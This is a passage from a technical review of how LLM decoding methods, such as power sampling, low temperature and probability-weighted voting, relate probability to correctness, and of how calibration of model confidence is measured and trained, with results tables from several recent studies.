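where $L_{\text{right}}$ and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers under the current $P_\alpha$. A little more sharpening therefore raises accuracy on a question exactly when the right answers to that question have the higher average log-probability. How the model's answers to different questions compare makes no difference.

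### Why a low temperature gives a different result

Lowering the temperature also sharpens, but it works on one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain the difference by comparing the weights that a candidate token $v$ receives. Let both sums run over all texts that continue the present one with $v$:

$$\text{temperature } 1/\alpha: \Bigl(\sum_y P(y)\Bigr)^{\alpha} \qquad \text{power distribution: } \sum_y P(y)^{\alpha}.$$

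Sampling at a low temperature can give a token a large weight because the token leads to many improbable texts. The power distribution gives more weight to a token that leads to a few probable texts.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented model that answers "What is 2 + 2?" It begins with PLAN 40% of the time and GUESS 60%. After PLAN, it always does the calculation and then answers 4 with probability 0.95. After GUESS, it answers 4 with probability 0.55. Its only other answer is 5.

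| Output | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Fourth power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLAN, then 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| PLAN, then 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GUESS, then 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GUESS, then 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Right in total | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The low temperature makes planning rarer, because GUESS is the more likely first token and temperature is applied to each token without regard to what follows. Accuracy hardly improves. The power distribution makes planning more common, because "PLAN, then 4" is the most probable complete text.

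Ji and colleagues also prove that the power distribution is a low-temperature distribution with a correction. It gives token $v$ a probability proportional to

$$P(v \mid x, y_{<t})^\alpha\, \zeta(v), \qquad \zeta(v) = \sum_z P(z \mid x, y_{<t}, v)^\alpha,$$

where $z$ runs over everything that could follow $v$. In the example, $\zeta$ is 0.81 for PLAN and 0.13 for GUESS. The correction measures how concentrated the continuations are, not whether they are right. If planning led to the answer 5 with probability 0.95, the power distribution would favour it just as strongly.

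### Power sampling compared with reward training

Nobody can compute the sum over all texts in the power distribution's formula. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when this sum is unknown:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything from there on, again at 0.25.
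3. Replace the old text $y$ with the rewritten text $y'$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(y')^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{P(y)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\},$$
where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance that step 2 turns $y$ into $y'$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block. Stop when the text ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The unknown sum cancels out of the ratio. If $q$ is the same in both directions and $\alpha = 4$, a rewrite that doubles the probability always replaces the old text, and one that halves the probability replaces it one time in 16. With unlimited repetitions, the outputs would follow the power distribution exactly. On mathematics problems, the procedure generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

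Karan and Du tested it on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models, one specialised in mathematics, and on Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is already post-trained. They compared it with the same models after reward training with GRPO on mathematics problems. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The scores are percentages.

| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
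| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
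| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came within four points of reward training on the Qwen models' mathematics scores and beat it on code, although it used no answer key and changed no parameters. It also beat GRPO by 0.5 to 1 point on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges general helpfulness. Its outputs on MATH500 were slightly longer than plain samples (679 tokens against 600), so shorter answers don't explain the gain there. With several attempts per problem, power sampling solved more of MATH500 than GRPO, and with many attempts it matched the base model. It therefore kept the rare correct answers that some reward-trained models lose.

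These results are the best evidence for the claim that base models already rank correct solutions above wrong ones, but a low temperature accounts for most of the improvement in most rows. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH500, lowering the temperature added 19.4 points, and power sampling added another 5.8. The lead over GRPO is largest on code with Phi-3.5-mini, at 59.8 points, in large part because GRPO training on mathematics had made that model worse at code. The two Qwen models also have identical plain-sampling scores on HumanEval and GPQA, which is odd and makes those baselines less trustworthy.

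Ji and colleagues replaced the repeated rewriting with an estimate of $\zeta$ from sampled continuations. This cut the time per MATH500 problem for Qwen2.5-Math from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, and the new sampler scored at least as well as the original algorithm in all their comparisons. Simpler methods sometimes scored higher. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math, self-consistency with 16 samples scored 78.9%, against 75.8% for the new sampler. On GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, sampling at a temperature of 0.25 scored 43.0%, against 36.4%. Power sampling added only 1 to 3 points on a DeepSeek model that had already received reward training, as one would expect if that training had already done much of the sharpening.

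### What happens closer to the true power distribution

The gains may not come from the power distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that practical samplers do not come close to sampling from it and instead search for probable texts. One of these samplers, Power-SMC, extends many partial texts in parallel, and occasionally discards those with little weight and copies the rest. When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 texts, the number with substantial weight fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the finished texts came from only six distinct beginnings. Raising $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 4 made little difference to how probable the outputs were, although it would have shifted the true power distribution.

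They also tried a cruder search that keeps the four most probable of 16 partial texts every 64 tokens and copies them. It came within about a point of Power-SMC on MATH500 for all three models tested. On GPQA it did 1.5 to 3.2 points worse, so simple selection reproduces the gains better on mathematics than on science questions.

Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the true distribution more closely. This is possible because, with a reward of $\beta(\alpha - 1)\log P_0(y)$, the optimum of reward training is $P_0^\alpha$. The table shows the results at $\alpha = 4$.

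| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power-SMC | Trained to match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, MATH500 | 39.0 | 63.1 | 70.6 | failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, GPQA | 28.6 | 31.4 | 31.9 | failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.9 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 38.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 43.6 |
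| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 29.1 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 29.2 |

The strongest model gained on both benchmarks. Phi-3.5-mini gained two points over low-temperature sampling on mathematics and nothing on GPQA. Karan and Du had reported a nine-point gain on GPQA for the same model, but with a different sampler and measured against plain sampling. Talwar and colleagues conclude that sharpening works only if the model is already reasonably good at the task. They also write that picking the most probable of several low-temperature samples beats their trained models on GPQA, but in their own results both trained models scored higher (41.0 against 36.5, and 29.2 against 28.7).

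The base model failed in the first two rows because its outputs became far too short as training brought it closer to the power distribution. Short texts have the same advantage here as the empty translation had in exact search. The practical samplers avoid this problem because they never get close enough to the distribution they are supposed to sample from. Post-training seems to prevent it in the instruct models by teaching them how long an answer should be.

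Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also train a model on the outputs of a power sampler, but they correct for length, so that a text gains no weight by ending early. They report that it scores up to 23 points higher on MATH500 than the untrained model at the same temperature, and 3.8 points higher than GRPO. They caution that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their main test model, improves under many kinds of training, even with rewards unrelated to correctness. But they also saw gains in other model families, including 4.4 points on a DeepSeek model that had already received reward training. They aimed for an exponent of 4, but the sharpening they measured in a smaller Qwen model corresponded to exponents between 1.19 and 2.02. Their results are therefore evidence for mild sharpening with a length correction, not for raising probabilities to the fourth power.

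### More probability on right answers, worse votes

Sharpening can make a right answer more probable and still cause a majority vote to pick a wrong one. Suppose three different solutions reach the right answer, each with a probability of 10%. One wrong solution has 20%, and fifty others have 1% each and all reach different answers. The right answer leads by 30% to 20%, so a vote among enough unsharpened samples picks it. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the right answer to 40% but the main wrong answer to 53%, so the vote picks the wrong answer. This happens because the power distribution favors the most probable individual solution, even when several less probable solutions that share an answer have a higher total.

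Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this in practice. They drew eight samples per problem from each of three models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters. They then weighted each sample by $P(y)^{\alpha-1}$ instead of drawing new samples from the power distribution. A sample appears with probability $P(y)$, so this weight makes it count in proportion to $P(y)^\alpha$. Each cell below gives the percentage scores for one random sample, an equal vote and a vote weighted for $\alpha = 4$, in that order.

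| Benchmark | Nemotron-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 17.5 / 24.4 / 22.5 | 34.4 / 36.6 / 38.3 | 29.1 / 33.4 / 34.8 |
| LiveAoPSBench (mathematics) | 21.5 / 34.1 / 15.7 | 59.2 / 64.7 / 62.9 | 44.2 / 50.2 / 46.4 |
| PHYSICS | 18.9 / 23.9 / 16.9 | 69.4 / 72.9 / 71.0 | 36.0 / 43.2 / 39.3 |

Weighting the votes by probability was less accurate than counting them equally in seven of nine cases, by up to 18.5 points. It was still more accurate than a single random sample in seven cases, so the probabilities carried some information about which answers were right. In the other two cases, both with Nemotron, it was less accurate than a random sample.

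Part of the trouble is that the same exponent has very different effects on different problems. At $\alpha = 4$, a gap of 1 between two samples' log-probabilities changes their relative weight by a factor of 20. A gap of 10, which is easy to reach over thousands of tokens, changes it by a factor of about ten trillion, so a single sample effectively decides the result. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the log-probability with the sample's rank among the eight and limited how much weight a high rank could add. This method beat the equal vote in five cases, tied in one and never scored more than a point below it. The largest gain was 1.5 points, so the ranking added little to the equal vote.

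### Four ways to compare probability with correctness

Zenn and Geiping separate several questions that studies of decoding tend to mix up. They used eight decoding methods:

- low temperature, top-k, top-p and ε-sampling, which drops every token below a fixed probability;
- beam search and best-of-N, which returns the most probable of $N$ samples;
- Power-SMC and the sampler of Ji and colleagues.

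The paper tested models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. It gives the number of models as 14 in one place and 12 in another, but it lists 14. The six benchmarks were MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval, MMLU (academic subjects), MedQA (medical exams) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

| What varies | What stays fixed | Are more probable outputs more often right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
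| The question | Model, benchmark and decoding method | Usually |
| The sampled answer | Model and question | Not reliably, except on MATH500 |
| A method's setting | Model, benchmark and method | About as often yes as no |
| The decoding method | Model and benchmark | Not consistently |

#### Across questions

To compare outputs across questions, Zenn and Geiping sorted them into ten equal groups by log-probability and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation was almost perfect on MATH500 and weaker but positive on four other benchmarks. Grouping makes correlations look stronger than they are for individual outputs, but rank correlations on the ungrouped outputs showed the same pattern. Log-probability per token also showed this pattern, so answer length does not explain it.

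The exception was IFEval, where the base models' more probable outputs were less often right, while the post-trained models showed a small positive correlation between probability and correctness. This fits the view that the probabilities describe a way of responding, because the ranking changed on instruction following, which post-training teaches. Base models may have seen too little text in which someone follows detailed instructions.

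The correlation across questions also grew with accuracy (coefficient 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones). So when a model is usually wrong on a benchmark, relying on its more probable answers helps little, and Zenn and Geiping warn that training the model on those answers could make it worse.

#### Among answers to one question

Probability and correctness can be correlated across questions even if a model's probabilities don't separate right answers from wrong ones within any single question. Suppose all of a model's answers to an easy question have a log-probability near −20 and 90% of them are right, while its answers to a hard question are all near −80 and 20% are right. Across the two questions, the more probable answers would be right far more often. But picking the most probable answer to either question would be no better than picking one at random, because the probabilities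 would reflect how hard the question is.

Models often seem to give wrong answers higher probability than correct ones. For each question, Zenn and Geiping took 32 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between probability and correctness. The correlations spread evenly around zero, so the likelier answer was wrong about as often as it was right. Only MATH500 had a positive average correlation. The correlation tended to be higher for questions that the model usually answered correctly, though the spread was wide.

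That last pattern is what we would expect if models are accurate about text, since sharpening strengthens whatever most of the samples agree on. It also helps explain why power sampling did so well in its early tests on MATH500. The evidence is limited because sampling at 0.25 had already removed most of the improbable answers. If those were mostly wrong, the relationship would be stronger in the full distribution than in these samples.

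#### Across settings and methods

Changing a method's setting to sharpen the distribution almost always produced more probable outputs, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Even when each method's best setting was chosen after seeing the results, none beat a temperature of 0.25 on every benchmark. The power samplers reliably found more probable texts, but these were not always more accurate. Beam search often produced less probable and less accurate texts, perhaps because the version used adjusts for length.

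Zenn and Geiping limited outputs to 3,072 tokens because the power samplers need so much compute. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models often reached this limit before giving an answer, so Zenn and Geiping turned that mode off. The findings may not hold when models reason at length, as developers now let many of them do.

#### Votes weighted by probability

If likelier answers to a question were more often right, it would help to weight each vote by the probability of the sampled text:

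$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid x)\, \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

Weighting votes by probability among plain samples amounts to voting under the squared distribution, because probable texts already appear more often. Zenn and Geiping found that equal votes mostly did better than weighted ones for samples drawn at low temperature. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but its summary of the findings and the caption of the relevant figure both support this result. For samples from a power sampler, the weighting made no consistent difference. Equal votes among these samples mostly did better than ordinary self-consistency on MATH500 and mostly did worse on GPQA and MMLU, in line with what Yang and colleagues saw.

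In these results, an answer's share of the samples was a better guide to correctness than the probability of any one text. This supports the view that the mistake is choosing the most probable text, at least when answers are short enough to tally across samples.

### Rankings at a single uncertain step

A model may rank candidates for a single token more reliably than it ranks whole texts. The log-probability of a text is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms, and most of them reflect wording, so they can outweigh the few that reflect whether a solution is right.

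*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), which Zenn and Geiping cite and Geiping co-wrote, found that low-probability tokens tend to occur when a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge. When a model is uncertain because many continuations are equally good, choosing one at random does no harm. But suppose only one continuation is right, and the model gives its best candidate a probability of 20% and eighty others 1% each. Sampling would pick another token four times out of five. Li and colleagues therefore propose taking the most probable token at low-confidence steps and sampling elsewhere.

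Taking the top candidate at uncertain steps goes against the common idea that a model should explore more where it is unsure. It also assumes less about the model than power sampling does, since only the top candidate at those steps has to be better than a random draw. But it could bring back the loops that greedy decoding causes in long reasoning, depending on how often such steps occur.

### What would settle the question

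The deciding comparison is between right and wrong answers to the same question. A good test would draw several hundred plain samples per question, with a token limit high enough for nearly all of them to finish. It would include base models, their post-trained versions and reasoning models. Some questions should be ones people get wrong in many different ways, and others should have a well-known misconception as their usual wrong answer, to show whether the ranking follows the truth or what most writers say.

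Comparing texts of equal length would show whether an answer's share of the samples is still the better guide when short texts have no advantage. Correcting the faults in the end marker and the tail would show whether those faults cause the harm from strong sharpening. If reward training reversed the order of two answers without changing the model's information about the question, the ranking would reflect the model's way of responding.

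Such a test would also have to give every method the same number of generated tokens. A power sampler that uses nine times as many tokens as a single sample should be compared with a majority vote among nine samples. Karan and Du's main comparison did not include such a vote.

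## Whether the probabilities are calibrated

A model is calibrated if its confidence in an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. A model can rank its answers perfectly without being calibrated. If it gave every right answer a confidence of 40% and every wrong one 30%, the ranking would have no mistakes, but the answers given 40% would be right every time and those given 30% would never be right.

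### How researchers measure calibration

A test of calibration needs a confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is right. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots the second number against the first. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's lie below it, and an underconfident model's lie above it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin $B_m$:

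$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them (80%) are right, and it gives another 40 a confidence of 0.6 and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps weighted by the number of answers, is 0.06. The model is right 72% of the time overall, so a program that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.72 would have an ECE of zero, even though its confidence scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

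Two other measures detect this. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
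| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| Always 0.72 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) adds that the ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins and that AUROC measures only ranking.

The result also depends on which probability counts as the confidence.

| Level | Confidence | Counts as right if |
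| --- | --- | --- |
| Next token | Probability of a token | That token comes next in a human text |
| Multiple-choice letter | Probability of "A", "B", "C" or "D" | The letter matches the answer key |
| Meaning | Share of samples that give the most common answer | That answer is correct |
| Stated confidence | A figure the model writes, such as "80%" | The accompanying answer is correct |

A model can do well at one level and badly at another. For example, a base model can have well-calibrated next-token probabilities on human text and still drift when it continues its own text.

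### Early results on multiple-choice questions

The first strong results came from multiple-choice questions answered by letter, where each answer is a single token and its probability is not split between different wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated when the prompt listed the lettered options, and calibration generally improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse. The models could compare the listed options, but the results were weaker evidence that they could judge each option on its own.

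A model that Anthropic had trained further on human preferences looked badly calibrated. Raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, a 95% to 5% split between two options becomes 76% to 24%. Preference training seems mainly to have made this model's probabilities too extreme, because a single temperature could not have worked on all three tests if the training had scrambled them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier training might do damage that no temperature could fix.

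OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training on calibration well known with two plots for part of the MMLU test. Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 gave each answer letter closely matched how often that letter was right, but the match was much worse afterwards.

### Calibration of meaning

Most questions that people put to a model have no lettered options. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested free answers by grouping them by meaning:

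1. Give the model a question, preceded by five worked examples, and draw 50 plain samples.
2. Reduce each sample to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. For final answers to mathematics problems, a program that compares strings can usually do this. For other answers, another language model judges which ones match.
3. Take the most common answer. Its share of the 50 samples is the semantic confidence.
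4. Check whether that answer is correct, and repeat for up to 10,000 questions per dataset.

The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time. In the invented rain model, no single string has a probability above 0.27, but the answer "no rain" has a semantic confidence of 0.55.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered mathematics problems from GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They answered with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning.

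#### Why training on tokens could calibrate meanings

Log loss scores tokens, not their meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that training on it can still produce semantic calibration because a semantically miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss further.

Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its top answer 70%, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every string that expresses the top answer by 0.64 and rescale. The top answer's share falls to 60%. The relative probabilities of its different wordings stay the same, so only the split between the top answer and the rest affects the loss. The average loss on these questions falls by

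$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is perfectly calibrated in its top answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on the model's confidence, would lower its loss.

The next step is to assume that training finds the improvements that are easy for the network to learn, though it probably doesn't find every possible one. There are proofs of similar but weaker statements, though not of this one.

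Whether the adjustment is easy depends on what the model can predict about its own answer. A model can't rescale whole strings directly, because it produces them one token at a time. To multiply the weight of the top answer by $a$, it has to make the probability of each next token $v$ proportional to

$$P(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\bigl[1 - g(v) + a\,g(v)\bigr],$$

where $g(v)$ is the chance that the finished text will give the top answer if $v$ comes next. In the rain model, $g$ is 1 for "No", 0.7 for "Probably" and 0 for "Yes". Halving the weight of "no rain" therefore means lowering "No" from 0.20 to 0.14 and "Probably" from 0.50 to 0.45, and raising "Yes" from 0.30 to 0.41. A network without a good estimate of $g$ at the first token cannot make this change.

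A model is calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it cannot identify the correct one. Predicting the distribution is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" and much less plausible for a problem that takes ten steps to solve.

#### The three results

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, and nearly all of them were. Whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence made little difference. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as large ones, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. In the multiple-choice results, however, larger models were better calibrated.

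Post-training does not guarantee calibrated probabilities, and many post-trained models were overconfident. The cleanest comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained on example responses with ordinary log loss were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on preferences with DPO, was much less well calibrated. This fits the theory, because log loss is a proper scoring rule and the DPO objective is not.

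Even base models, which were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, became underconfident on the same problems when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

Underconfidence arises here because the test compares the share of samples that give the most common answer with how often that answer is right. When errors are scattered, the accuracy can be much higher than the share, as in a vote among independent judges. Suppose that 30 of 50 reasoned solutions end in the answer 18, and the other 20 make different mistakes and end in different numbers. The semantic confidence is 60%. If the most common answer is right on 98% of such questions, the model is underconfident by 38 points, although a single sample would still be right only about 60% of the time.

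A model could lower its loss by moving probability from those slips to 18, but it would have to do this from the first token of the solution, before it has worked out that the answer is 18. Reasoning produces an answer that the model could not have given immediately, which is why it helps and also why it removes the condition for calibration.

To test this condition, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to output the distribution of the model's final answers to GSM8K problems directly from the question. Calibration error was low where this was easy to learn. Most of the hard cases involved step-by-step reasoning, and these had high calibration error. The comparison had only 15 points, all from one model family and one dataset, but the test needs no answer key, so it could predict miscalibration on questions that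 nobody has graded.

#### Limits of the result

The result applies to the most common answer. It doesn't imply that an answer given in 10% of the samples is right 10% of the time, and Nakkiran and colleagues say we can't expect the whole distribution to be calibrated when there are many possible answers.

It also covers mostly short answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that nobody had established whether semantic calibration holds in long scientific answers whose steps depend on each other. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrasing a question can change a model's distribution of answers, and that sampling across several paraphrases gives an uncertainty measure that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

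Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result not to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the training text would not lead a model to predict the correct answers. They did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they listed the options in the prompt, which may make the true answer easier to recognise.

### What post-training leaves intact

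Post-trained models are often overconfident, but their probabilities can retain much of their information. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model to adjust a post-trained model's confidence, without labelled answers. On medical exam questions, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 25.2% to 5.4% for a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with example responses and DPO. With a small Gemma base model, the method cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

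A correction that uses only a model's raw confidence can't distinguish between questions with the same score. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. For each model, a correction can match the confidence for this group to its average accuracy, but can't identify which answers are wrong. Even so, after correction with labelled examples, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 4.8% on every benchmark in the study.

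Overconfidence also has causes other than reward training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that instruction-trained models are considerably more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Training on example responses can also harm calibration on questions unlike the examples. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that label smoothing, the technique that makes empty translations more likely, reduced this calibration error for every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

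### Rewarding calibration directly

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one, so nothing in this reward encourages calibration. Damani and colleagues proposed a replacement called RLCR, in which the model writes a confidence $q$ after its answer and loses reward if $q$ is far from the outcome $z$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

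$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2,$$

which is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average by writing 70% and 0.40 by writing 100%. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, becoming more accurate still pays.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty is a Brier score rather than log loss. With log loss, a model with an even chance of being right would score $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average if it honestly reported 50% confidence, but it could score 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

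*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. Training compares the first figure with the share of attempts at that problem that succeed, and the second with whether that answer is right. The researchers trained two Cohere models on 30,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 others. In the table, "early confidence" is a simplified version of an earlier method that asks for a figure only before reasoning. The CALIBER results are for the figure given after answering.

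| Training | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 7B: accuracy | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC | 30B: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output format only | 0.208 | 0.644 | 76.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 | 75.1% |
| Correctness reward | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| Early confidence | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
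| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

Rewarding correctness alone made the models more accurate, but their stated confidence gave almost no indication of which answers were right. RLCR and CALIBER both largely fixed this while losing less than two points of accuracy. The larger model trained on early confidence has an excellent ECE but an AUROC close to chance, much like the program that always gives 0.72.

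Finlay and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method on the same 1,000 problems used for these scores, so the scores make the methods look somewhat better than they are. The gains carried over to other kinds of question but did not always leave the model well calibrated. On GPQA's science questions, the larger CALIBER model had an ECE of 0.025, against 0.400 for the one trained on correctness alone. On SimpleQA, where both were right about 5% of the time, CALIBER's model was still badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.399 against the other model's 0.942.

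Stated confidence is hard to train because the model writes it as text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that in reward training, a model learns only from the figures it produces. If it always writes 95%, it never gets a reward for writing 60%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated figures cluster on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even when training rewards calibration. Its alternative does not sample the confidence as text, so training can adjust it directly. Finlay and colleagues found the same clustering and addressed it by training only the early figure for the first 100 or 400 steps.

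#### Rewarding agreement among samples

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CSR, a training method that doesn't use stated confidence. CSR samples several answers to a question and adds a second reward to the one for correctness. If an answer agrees with a share $s$ of the other samples, its second reward is $s$ if it is right and $1-s$ if it is wrong. If five of eight samples are wrong, each wrong answer gets 1 if they all differ, but only 0.43 if they are all the same. Training therefore pushes the model toward right answers that agree and wrong answers that differ.

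Three models were trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and the results were averaged over HotpotQA and three other question sets.

| Model family | ECE before | Correctness reward only | CSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

AUROC also rose, from 0.75 to 0.83 for Llama. But CSR reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, where the Llama model reached 27.0%, compared with 30.8% with the correctness reward alone.

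These errors can't be compared with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, because Yu and colleagues compute confidence from the entropy of the groups of answers instead of the top answer's share. Their formula gives a confidence of 0.54 when the answers split 70% to 30%, so a model would count as underconfident even if its top answer were correct in exactly 70% of such cases.

### What outsiders can check

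Anyone who can sample from a closed model can group its answers and test their calibration. But comparing a model before and after post-training requires the base version, which the developers of the leading closed models seldom release. The detailed evidence therefore comes mostly from open models, most of which are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports they checked on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They describe the review as an illustration, so they may have missed some results.

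### Consequences for the four views

The results for base models are good evidence that the mistake is to look for the most probable string. The strings that express an answer may each have a tiny probability, but their total probability is a usable estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Someone who looked only at the most probable string would miss this total.

The calibration results also narrow the claim that training distorts the distribution. Base models would not be this well calibrated if bad tokens and misplaced end markers seriously distorted the probabilities of short answers. The loss argument suggests that distortion is more likely where correcting it would require the model to predict how its own text will end, as in step-by-step solutions. Long texts may be another case, which would fit the rising entropy in text that base models generate.

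Trivia and school mathematics are poor tests of the view that models are accurate about text and not about truth. The training text mostly answers these questions correctly, so calibration to text and calibration to truth nearly coincide. The two should differ on questions about popular misconceptions, and testing free answers to those would be more informative than another trivia benchmark. They also differ, more mildly, in reasoning base models, which are underconfident because their most common answer is more likely to be true than its share of the samples suggests.

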